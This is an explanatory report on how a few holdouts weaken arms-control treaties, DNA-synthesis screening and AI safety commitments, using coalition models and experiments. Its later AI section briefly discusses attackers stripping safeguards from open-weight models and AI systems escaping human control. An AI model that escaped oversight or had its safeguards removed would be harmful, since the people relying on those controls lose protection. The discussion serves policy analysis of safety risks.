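# How much a few holdouts undermine otherwise universal safety commitments

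## What is a holdout, and how can it harm a commitment that others keep?

A safety commitment is a promise by states or companies not to do something dangerous, or to do it only with stated precautions. Few such commitments are universal. All but eight governments have joined the treaty against biological weapons, and about four in five have renounced anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them. A *holdout* is a state or company that can do the restricted thing and has not accepted the commitment, and a *member* is one that has accepted it. Arms control has long faced the problem of how much a few holdouts can undermine what the members do, and the same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI).

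The AI cases involve companies as well as governments. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A *voluntary AI safety framework* is a set of safety promises that developers or governments make without being legally required to.

Treaties are legally binding, and joining one usually takes two steps. A government signs to declare its intention to join, and later ratifies to take on the duty. A latecomer can do both at once by acceding. A state that signs but does not ratify remains outside the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the ban on chemical weapons, reported that Israel was the only state that had signed the ban but not ratified it (OPCW, 2025), and that six Israeli representatives had registered as observers at the members' conference. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan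 had not signed.

### Who is a holdout and who is not

South Sudan shows why the definition includes the words "able to". A state that stays out of a treaty but has no means of making the weapon does little more than leave the membership incomplete. The ability needed depends on what is restricted. Nuclear weapons require an industrial effort that few countries can manage. Biological weapons are easier to develop, transfer and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations disarmament office. Almost anyone can obtain mines, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists twelve countries where non-government groups had newly used them. So an actor too weak to matter under one commitment may be a serious holdout under another, and cheaper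 technology can make a weak actor a serious holdout.

A holdout breaks no promise because it never made one, whereas a member that cheats does what it promised not to do while remaining a member. Syria belonged to the chemical weapons ban when its forces repeatedly used poison gas in the civil war. Its fellow members took away its voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after the Assad government fell, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). The penalty was largely symbolic, but even that is unavailable against North Korea, which has not joined the ban and so has no vote to lose. Sudan, another member, is under examination over unproven allegations that its army used chemical weapons such as chlorine. In November 2026 it lost its place in the African line-up for the Executive Council of the organisation that oversees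 the ban, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

A member that leaves does so openly and usually gives notice. The Republic of Lithuania (2025) told the other members of the mine ban that it had submitted its withdrawal on 27 June 2025 and expected it to take effect six months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue prepared for the US Congress, lists the United States' withdrawals from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and from one on observation flights in 2020. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the former member is a holdout like any other if it is able to do what the commitment restricts. Its exit may affect the remaining members more than a long-standing refusal would, because they had planned on its restraint.

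In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban for itself while it fought Russia. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, records that the other members rejected this and held that the duties apply at all times, including during war. Ukraine is therefore still a member, and researchers for the campaign against landmines have found it using mines.

A *hollow member* has signed a commitment but, on some point, does not do what it promised. The term covers neglect as well as Syria's gas attacks and Ukraine's open breach. In 1986, members of the biological weapons treaty agreed to exchange yearly information on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), by the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit,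 lists 113 reports for a single year from 189 members. About two in five members therefore did not do one of the easier things they had agreed to, though a missing report is not evidence of a weapon.

A state can also refuse to sign and yet behave much as the members do. The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine ban, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a long article on the treaty's anniversary. Holdouts are often accused of *free riding*, which means enjoying the safety that comes from others' restraint without showing the same restraint. A state that keeps its mines and lays them when convenient, while its neighbours destroy theirs, is free riding. The charge is a good deal weaker against a state that stays out but lays no mines, because in practice it has accepted a good part of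 the restraint. The charge still has some force, because that state has kept the option of changing its mind, which is valuable and which the members don't have.

### Four kinds of harm

Free riding is unfair, but unfairness alone makes nobody less safe. A holdout makes members less safe in four ways.

A holdout can do the dangerous thing itself, as India and Pakistan did when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998 without having joined the treaty that limits who may have them. It can gain an advantage over members. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, said Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". It can supply others, as the United States did when it decided in 2024 to transfer anti-personnel mines to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). It can also lead members to weaken or leave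 the commitment. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland quit the mine ban within a few months, and Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that they gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the reason.

This evidence varies in strength. Nobody disputes the nuclear tests, but the "asymmetric advantage" is the judgement of a government that is at war and has its own suspension to defend, and it offers no measurement of how much the mines changed the fighting. The stated reason for the five departures could also be a convenient one, but the dates support it. Russia was outside the mine ban from the start, and its western neighbours joined anyway, Estonia in 2004 and Finland as late as 2012. ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, places their change of mind after the invasion of 2022. They had therefore tolerated Russia's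 refusal to sign for years, until it also started a large war.

The four harms also differ in whose decision causes the damage. A holdout that builds or uses a weapon can harm members even if they all keep the commitment. When the harm comes from members leaving, it depends partly on their own decision, since they could have stayed. This difference matters for any remedy because members have more control over their own reactions than over the holdout.

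One harm can also lead to another. Fear of a holdout's advantage led members including Lithuania and Finland to leave the mine ban. LRT (2025), the Lithuanian public broadcaster, carried a Reuters report that the two countries were set to produce anti-personnel mines for themselves and for Ukraine, which is still a member. Lithuania's deputy defence minister said Lithuania would order tens of thousands of these mines. Holdouts can also keep other states from joining. Armenia declared in 1997 that it supported the ban but would join only if its neighbours made a similar commitment, and UNODA (2025) still lists that statement as its position.

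Members that cheat can gain an advantage in the same way as holdouts. According to the Congressional Research Service, American critics of arms control argue that without strict enforcement, the United States keeps to the terms while other countries do not. If they are right, getting the last holdout to sign may change less than it seems to, because complying members face much the same risk if the new signatory cheats.

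### Depth, breadth and what a count of members leaves out

A commitment's *depth* is how much it demands, and its *breadth* is how many accept it. Negotiators often have to give up some of one to get more of the other, as with the mine ban. In the mid-1990s governments were discussing mines in United Nations talks that needed every state to agree. The heaviest users would not agree to much, so the talks produced only modest limits. Canada and a group of small and middle powers then wrote a separate treaty outside those talks. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and allows no reservations. To get that depth, Canada's group gave up the participation of China, Russia and the United States.

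Depth also includes how thoroughly anyone checks compliance. The biological weapons treaty is as absolute in its wording as the mine ban, but no international organisation exists to carry it out. The unit that serves its members had a staff of three until a conference in 2022 decided to add a fourth. The chemical weapons ban does have an international organisation to carry it out, which is examining the allegations against Sudan.

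A count of signatures or members measures breadth, but not how much capability remains outside, because it gives every state the same weight. UNODA estimates what each of the eight states outside the biological weapons treaty would owe towards its running costs: $11,922 for Israel, $128 for Haiti and $21 for Eritrea, for example. These sums follow the United Nations scale for sharing costs and do not measure laboratories or weapons, but they give some idea of how much the eight states differ, even though each counts as one missing state.

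The mine ban's membership total is even more misleading. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 and 2026 while the five European states left, a net loss of two from a membership of more than 160. But five armies on or near Russia's border are now free to lay mines again, and the accession of two Pacific island states does nothing to offset that. The states that never joined also matter a great deal. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) cites a reminder from the UN human rights office that they include permanent members of the Security Council and states with considerable stockpiles.

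The states most likely to stay out of a weapons treaty are those that have the weapon or want it, because they have the most to lose by joining. A state with no weapons programme gives up nothing by renouncing one. A treaty can therefore include almost every state and still lack the few whose restraint would matter most. Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

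The number of countries in a treaty is also a poor guide to whether they comply with it. Syria was a member of the chemical weapons ban while its forces used gas, and it counted as one member, just as Switzerland did. Evidence of compliance has to come from other sources, such as inspections or the destruction of stocks. The mine ban does well on stockpile destruction. According to campaigners' figures in Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

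The table gives the membership of the five treaties that supply most of the evidence on holdouts. The mine ban figure is the official one, from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026), and press reports in late November 2026 gave the same number. The chemical weapons total comes from the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The biological weapons total of 189 comes from the United Nations, but *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190.

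| Treaty | What it asks | Members | Main holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five recognised nuclear powers negotiate towards disarmament; all other members forgo nuclear weapons | All but four states (September 2025) | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions | More than 180 signatures, but not in force | United States and China (signed only); India, Pakistan and North Korea (not signed) |
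| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons; destruction of stocks | 193 | Israel (signed only), Egypt, North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological or toxin weapons | 189 (April 2026) | Israel; Egypt and Syria (signed only) |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | No anti-personnel mines; destruction of stocks; clearance of mined land | 162 (November 2026) | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States; five former members |

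The nuclear test ban treaty is an exception because it cannot take effect until certain named states ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and a few such refusals have kept it out of force.

Several states appear more than once in the right-hand column, but a state that holds out against one commitment may belong to another. Russia and the United States, for example, have joined the chemical and biological weapons bans but not the mine ban. Holdouts can also join later. By the time Scheinman (2001) called South Africa, Argentina and Brazil "hold-out states" in *Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, all three had joined the nuclear treaty. South Africa did so after building about half a dozen nuclear weapons and dismantling them.

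## When does one holdout cancel the benefit, and when does it hardly matter?

If one actor in ten refuses a safety commitment, the other nine may lose a tenth of the safety they hoped for or all of it, depending on how the actors' efforts combine.

Economists used to assume that such efforts add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities: everyone may get only as much protection as the least careful actor provides, or as much as the best one provides. Many cases fall in between, and *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the ends of a range. The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to relations between states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, which Anomaly (2009) reviewed under the same title.

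In an *additive risk*, each actor contributes a share, so a holdout leaves only its own share in place. Greenhouse gas emissions are an example. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, as Anomaly points out, so little would be lost if they refused to cut their emissions.

As long as polio survives in one country, it can spread to others, so one country's failure defeats the whole eradication effort. This is a *weakest-link risk*, in which the least careful actor sets the level of danger for everyone.

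Sometimes one effort is enough. If one country builds a system that can deflect an asteroid, every country is safer, and those that contributed nothing don't reduce the benefit. Other efforts achieve little until they reach a certain size, or *threshold*. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gives the example of peacekeeping, which needs a force of a certain strength. A country that sends no troops does no harm if the others can raise enough without it, but it can cause the mission to fail if they fall just short.

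Weakest-link problems give actors the least reason to free ride, because an actor that neglects its part spoils the result for itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. This is reassuring only if the weakest actor wants the result and can afford its part. Some poor countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox, and the campaign needed about $100 million in outside funding.

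One holdout need not cancel the whole benefit, even when success depends on every country. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home before the worldwide campaign began. If the last infected country had failed to eliminate it, rich countries would have had to keep vaccinating, forgoing savings of about $350 million a year, but vaccination would still have protected them.

### Ten developers and one holdout

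Suppose, using invented figures, that ten AI developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that these risks are independent, so a failure at one doesn't make a failure at another more likely. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Now suppose that a safety commitment cuts each member's risk to 0.2%. If all ten developers join, the total risk falls to 2.0%. If only nine join, it falls to 3.7%, so the one holdout removes about 11% of the benefit of full membership.

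That result depends on the size of the group and the length of time considered. With three developers instead of ten, one holdout removes about a third of the benefit. Time matters because a risk that looks small in one year accumulates if the holdout never joins. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one disaster is 98% if no developers join, 33% if all ten join and 53% if nine join, so one holdout removes about 31% of the benefit.

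The holdout may also be more dangerous than the others. If its risk is 20% a year, ten times the usual figure, nine members can only reduce the total from 33.3% to 21.4%. If the holdout had joined and cut its own risk to 0.2%, the total would have been 2.0%. Its refusal to join loses 62% of the benefit. The outcome is worse if the commitment makes the holdout more reckless, for example because it sees a chance to overtake cautious rivals. If its risk began at 2% like everyone else's and then rose above about 17%, the total risk would be higher than if nobody had made the commitment.

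A holdout can also grow through *displacement*, which is when dangerous activity moves from members to the holdout because the members have restricted it. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes this happening with pollution. Countries that cut emissions raise their own industries' costs, and production shifts to countries that have not. In the ten-developer example, suppose that all ten start with equal business and that a developer twice the usual size carries as much risk as two. If a fifth of the members' customers move to the holdout, 30% of the benefit is lost. If half of them move, 57% is lost. The loss is always slightly larger than the holdout's share of the business after customers have moved, so that share is a better guide to the loss than the number of holdouts.

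Finally, the danger may come from attackers who misuse a developer's model. Even if ordinary customers stay where they are, attackers have good reason to seek out the one developer without safeguards. If they all do so, the nine members' precautions stop none of them and the risk returns to 18.3%. With an equally careless holdout, the risk is 3.7% again if attackers cannot tell which developer lacks safeguards, and each picks one at random and tries only once.

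| What the holdout is like | Risk with no members | Risk with nine members | Risk with ten members | Benefit forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 18.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Ten times as risky from the start | 33.3% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 62% |
| Gains a fifth of members' customers | 18.3% | 6.9% | 2.0% | 30% |
| Gains half of members' customers | 18.3% | 11.3% | 2.0% | 57% |
| Attracts every attacker | 18.3% | 18.3% | 2.0% | 100% |

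### Synthetic DNA: attackers who can choose their supplier

Companies that make synthetic DNA face the problem in the last row of the table. Laboratories order custom DNA online, but a few orders could help someone make a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing an order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* managed to order a piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

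In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders. They said that together they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but EBRC notes that the consortium did not require retesting.

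An attacker needs only one willing supplier, and many suppliers are outside the consortium, so covering 80% of the market achieves less than it would if the risk were additive. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 makers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 700 DNA providers, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. The larger total probably includes many makers of short pieces of DNA, and 69 is a minimum because some of the other providers may screen without advertising it.

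Consortium members have not done much better than other firms in tests of their screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genome to a fictitious organisation. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members and 24 of the 25 other firms. IFP says that experts hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study with similar findings, but that several unpublished studies also found screening inadequate. If these results are right, getting the remaining firms to sign would achieve little until the members' own screening worked.

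IFP nevertheless argues that screening by the other suppliers helps even if one does not screen. A supplier that refuses an order can report the customer, and an attacker who does not know which suppliers screen may decide not to order at all. The guide compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars those were.

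The guide also draws on a mathematical model of an attacker, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. In the model, the attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or try again after a refusal. Screening by only a few suppliers achieved almost nothing, but risk fell quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screened. The guide describes this as a gradual threshold and sets a target of 80%.

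A simpler calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and that each attacker chooses among all suppliers at random. If a refusal has no consequences, the attacker can keep trying until someone ships the order, and screening stops nobody. If every refusal ends the attempt, because the police step in or the attacker is scared off, screening stops 80% of attackers. If half of all refusals end the attempt, it stops two-thirds. If half of refusals end the attempt but only 20% of suppliers screen, it stops one attacker in nine.

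The argument also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. The US government has decided to publish one anyway, under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the list will show buyers which suppliers meet federal standards. The list may also help attackers avoid those suppliers, although unlisted firms may still screen.

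Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify customers, and report suspicious orders. The requirements take full effect in October 2027. A federal standards agency will test the screening, whereas the previous rules relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances.

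The policy leaves out privately funded buyers, who matter because an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). Two bills in Congress could extend screening to suppliers whose customers have no federal funding. The policy also covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Zakaria and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the European Union had proposed binding rules and New Zealand had a bill, while Britain relied on voluntary guidance.

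Partial rules can push business towards firms that do little screening, which can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Zakaria and colleagues do not measure how much business has moved, but they warn that these firms may attract customers whose orders would raise questions elsewhere. Rules in a large market can also improve screening in other countries. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the evidence shows that attackers could get through but not how many attacks screening has prevented.

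### Which kind of risk does AI pose?

Experts usually sort AI risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes deliberate misuse, systems that pursue goals people did not intend, and harm that arises as AI becomes part of society, though it notes that most real risks combine several causes. The cause of a risk does not settle how much one holdout matters, and several of these risks can reasonably be read in more than one way.

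The clearest weakest-link case is misuse of an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse a request, close an account or alert the police. But someone with a downloaded copy can remove the safeguards and try as often as they like. As in the DNA calculation where a refusal has no consequences, the deterrence that IFP relies on largely disappears. If one holdout releases a sufficiently dangerous model, other developers' precautions with similar models no longer keep its dangerous abilities from attackers.

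A holdout's model may not be dangerous enough to cancel the benefit, or an attacker may need more than the model. IFP describes a trial in which 153 people new to biology did eight weeks of laboratory work. AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although people with access to them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about the present, but it does show that help with separate steps may not be enough to produce a finished weapon. A careless developer may therefore do little harm until its models pass some threshold of ability. This is why the *capability gap*, the time by which its best model trails the best available, matters so much. Even past that threshold, DNA screening and other barriers could stop some attackers.

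Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended and people cannot stop it. One such system could harm everyone, but that alone does not make loss of control a weakest-link risk. In the ten-developer example, a single disaster could also harm everyone, yet an ordinary holdout removed only 11% of the benefit. The members' precautions were still worth having because they made nine other possible disasters less likely.

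One holdout cancels nearly all the benefit only if a careless developer is very likely to lose control. If the holdout's risk is 90% a year, precautions by the other nine developers reduce the total risk only from 91.7% to 90.2%. The disagreement over holdouts is therefore about how hard AI is to control. Someone who believes that powerful AI will almost certainly escape control unless its developer takes great care has good reason to regard a single holdout as fatal, while someone who thinks each developer has a small chance of failure should value every additional member.

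Most accidents look additive. If a self-driving car crashes or a hiring program rejects people unfairly, the harm falls mainly on those who encounter that system, and better practice elsewhere still protects other people. The weakest-link argument is stronger where systems depend on one another. Grey and Segerie include failures that spread through connected infrastructure among the wider risks of AI. Through such connections, a holdout's faulty system could disrupt members' systems too, so failures would no longer be independent.

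Safety research is closest to the best-effort case. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect a dangerous flaw and publishes it, everyone can use the method. A holdout that contributes nothing does not make the discovery less useful, but it may decline to use it. Scientists in one country developed the polio vaccines, but eradication requires every country to stop the disease. Similarly, free tools for checking DNA sequences already exist, but many DNA suppliers still do not screen.

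## Why do some stay out, and how many must join?

An actor can want a safety commitment to succeed and still prefer to stay outside it, because it bears the full burden of its own restraint while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties. Their standard result, which Barrett (1994) reached in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, is that when many countries share a resource, an agreement that no outside authority enforces can achieve little more than the countries would have achieved without it.

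### Why only three join

A simple version of the model has N identical actors, each choosing how much effort to put into safety. The efforts add up, as in an additive risk, and everyone benefits from the total. Each actor's payoff is

b × (total effort) − (c/2) × (own effort)²

Here b is the value to each actor of one unit of effort by anyone, and c determines how quickly the cost of effort rises. An outsider considers only its own benefit, so it supplies b/c units, beyond which more effort would cost it more than it gains. Coalition members choose what is best for the whole coalition. A unit of effort is worth kb to the k members together, so each member supplies kb/c.

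To keep the numbers simple, let b and c both equal 1. An outsider then supplies 1 unit and a member supplies k. A member that leaves cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. Its own cut reduces total effort by k − 1. The k − 1 remaining members also cut back by one unit each, because their efforts now benefit one member fewer. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) units of safety. Staying pays only if the saving is no greater than the loss:

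(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

This holds only for coalitions of up to three. With three members, the saving and the loss from leaving are both 4, and economists usually assume that an actor with nothing to gain by leaving will stay. With four, a member would save 7.5 by leaving and lose only 6. The *stable coalition*, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, has three members here. Changing b or c changes the saving and the loss in the same proportion, and N does not affect the comparison.

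The coalition therefore matters less as the number of actors grows. With ten actors, total effort is 10 without an agreement, 16 with the stable coalition and 100 if everyone cooperates. With a hundred actors, the figures are 100, 106 and 10,000. If all ten actors in the first case cooperated, each would get a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 without an agreement. But an actor that left while the other nine kept cooperating would get 81.5.

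In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this kind of theory in the laboratory. Few players joined a coalition when its members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole.

### What lets more of them join

The coalition stays small partly because nobody punishes outsiders or rewards members. In the example, a member of a coalition of k gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving, so the penalty for leaving must be larger than that to keep it in. The gain is 1.5 in a coalition of four and 31.5 in a coalition of ten, which is nearly two-thirds of what each member earns under full cooperation. Trade restrictions are the usual proposed penalty, but they also cost the countries that impose them, so a holdout may doubt that members will impose a large one.

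Differences between actors can help if those with the most to gain pay the others. Suppose an eleventh actor values each unit of effort at 5 instead of 1. It could keep four of the ten in a coalition by paying them 1.5 each, or 6 in total. Total effort would rise by 6 units, worth 30 to the payer.

The model also assumes that outsiders ignore what members do. If some outsiders follow the members' lead, a member that leaves also loses some of the benefit of those outsiders' effort. A coalition of four would hold if one departure led outsiders to cut their effort by a total of 1.5 units. But if extra safety matters less when there is already plenty of it, outsiders may cut their own effort as members do more.

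Barrett's result was just as pessimistic when he modelled an agreement as a game that countries play repeatedly. In that game, they can punish a cheat later but will call off any punishment that hurts them too. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) gets large coalitions from a different change, which lets the other countries refuse to sign and try again later if one drops out of the talks.

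Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each country that does gives all ten a benefit of 1 a year and pays 4.5 a year itself. If one drops out and the other nine sign a permanent treaty, each of the nine gains 4.5 a year. If they wait a year for the tenth, they gain nothing that year and 5.5 a year afterwards. The extra 1 a year makes up for the lost year in about five years, so patient countries will wait. The tenth then has no reason to drop out, since it would only lose a year's benefit and still have to join.

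This relies on everyone expecting the tenth country to come back. It also assumes that the danger leaves time to wait, which is easier to believe about a slowly warming climate than about a technology that changes every few months.

### The smallest group that gains

After a stick injured ice hockey player Teddy Green's brain in 1969, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a paper on yes-or-no choices, with this story. He asked how many people must restrain themselves for those people to be better off than if nobody had, even though everyone else carries on as before.

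In the pollution example, five countries must join. If only four did, each would pay 4.5 and get a benefit of 4. With five, each would get 5. The outsiders would also get 5 and pay nothing. The five may resent this, but they still gain, so they don't need to wait for the rest.

Sometimes the number of holdouts matters more than the number of members. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to share the cost, however many others use it. But if some whalers agree to limit their catch, the result depends on how many others don't, and with enough unrestrained whalers, no group can gain by holding back. Displacement is complete in Schelling's hardest case, a crowded road where new drivers take up any space that others leave, so no number of members is enough.

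The last holdouts may be the hardest or the easiest to win over. In some of Schelling's examples, the advantage of staying out grows as more people join, while in other examples it shrinks. Full membership is not always best. If a scheme asks drivers to leave their cars at home two days a week, the total benefit might peak when about three-quarters take part, because the roads are then clear enough that the inconvenience to each additional driver outweighs the benefit of less traffic.

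### Making the agreement depend on numbers

A *minimum participation clause* is a rule that a commitment binds only once a stated number or set of actors has joined. In the ten-actor model, an actor in a coalition of all ten gets 50 if it stays and 81.5 if it leaves. If the agreement requires all ten, leaving ends the agreement and the actor gets 9.5, so it has no incentive to leave, even without a penalty or payment.

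Actors that want to free ride have a reason to accept such a clause, because it also binds the others. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to join. In the model, the countries chose a clause that sustained a coalition of only some of them.

Requiring everyone to join gives each actor a veto. If one of the ten refuses because it dislikes the agreement or wants to be paid for its signature, the other nine lose the whole benefit, even though they could have earned 41.5 each without it. The states named in the nuclear test ban have the same power. Requiring only seven members would allow three to refuse, but outsiders would then get 51.5 each and members only 27.5, so everyone would hope to be one of the three.

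The threat must also be believable. Once nine have joined and one has refused, the nine would do better to drop the clause and go ahead. If the holdout expects this, it has a strong reason to refuse. A strict clause therefore works best when members cannot easily change it, but that is also when a stubborn holdout does the most damage.

### What people do in experiments

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would go ahead without a holdout. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put some or all of them into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own earnings. Players first said whether they would bind themselves to contribute everything. The arrangement then took effect only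 if all the volunteers voted for it.

Three volunteers could gain without the fourth, earning 23.3 points each after a small fee, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player would earn 44 by contributing nothing. Groups of three volunteers went ahead only 23% of the time, while groups of four did so 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. In a second version, each point in the pot paid everyone 0.65 points, so two players were enough to gain. Groups of two or three volunteers still went ahead less than 40% of the time, compared with 91% for groups of four.

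Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals mainly by a dislike of unfair outcomes, and they point to a parallel in climate politics. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, Australia's environment minister doubted that the treaty could succeed without it. But some of the refusals in the experiment may have had little to do with fairness, because players lost little or nothing by refusing. In the first version, players without an arrangement contributed 4.2 points each on average, which left them with about 22.5 points, 0.8 less than three members would each have earned. In the second version, they averaged about 33.6 points without an arrangement, while two members would each have earned 25.

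Insisting that everyone join worked far less well in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, ran a similar experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve, in which having half the group join was always enough to produce a gain. The groups formed an arrangement in 39%, 15% and 11% of rounds. When most but not all of the group had volunteered, about one person in five always voted against going ahead. Since every volunteer had to agree, one such person could block the arrangement, and larger groups were more likely to contain one.

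Blocking the arrangement usually did not bring the holdouts in. After the volunteers rejected a nearly complete arrangement, a holdout volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four and 28% of the time in the larger groups. This only weakly supports Kováč and Schmidt's idea that refusing to sign without a holdout will persuade it to join. Governments may have more success because diplomats can bargain and make threats, which these players could not do.

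A holdout may also discourage others from contributing. For their experiment in *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) first identified selfish people, who gave little or nothing whatever others did, and people who gave more when others gave more. They then formed groups with different numbers of each type. Selfish players contributed less and also led the others to contribute less, and this second effect grew with the number of selfish players. It made no difference whether players knew what types were in their group.

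*One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), an earlier draft of the paper, describes 102 people who played 15 rounds in groups of three, with 20 tokens in each round. In the first round, players who knew that nobody in their group was selfish gave 16.0 tokens on average. The average was 9.1 in groups with one known selfish player. The selfish player's own low contribution could explain much of that gap, since the average would be 10.7 if two players gave 16 and the third gave nothing. The 16.0 figure comes from only three groups, and unlike the published paper, the draft found that knowing the players' types mattered. Contributions also fell over time in groups with no selfish players, so cooperation can decline even without a holdout.

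Would-be free riders can also change their behaviour. In *Making good cider out of bad apples*, Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018) found that such people cooperated more when players could signal what they expected of each other.

### Asking for less to get more members

Negotiators can also attract members by asking less of them. In the ten-actor model, for example, members could promise only a fraction of the effort that would be best for their coalition.

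| Fraction promised | Members in the stable coalition | Effort per member | Total effort of all ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Half | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| One third | 10 | 3.3 | 33 |
| One tenth | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Asking for a third of full effort achieves twice as much as asking for all of it, because all ten actors join. Asking for a tenth also attracts all ten but adds no effort, since each promises only the one unit it would have supplied anyway. The number of members therefore doesn't show whether an agreement increases effort.

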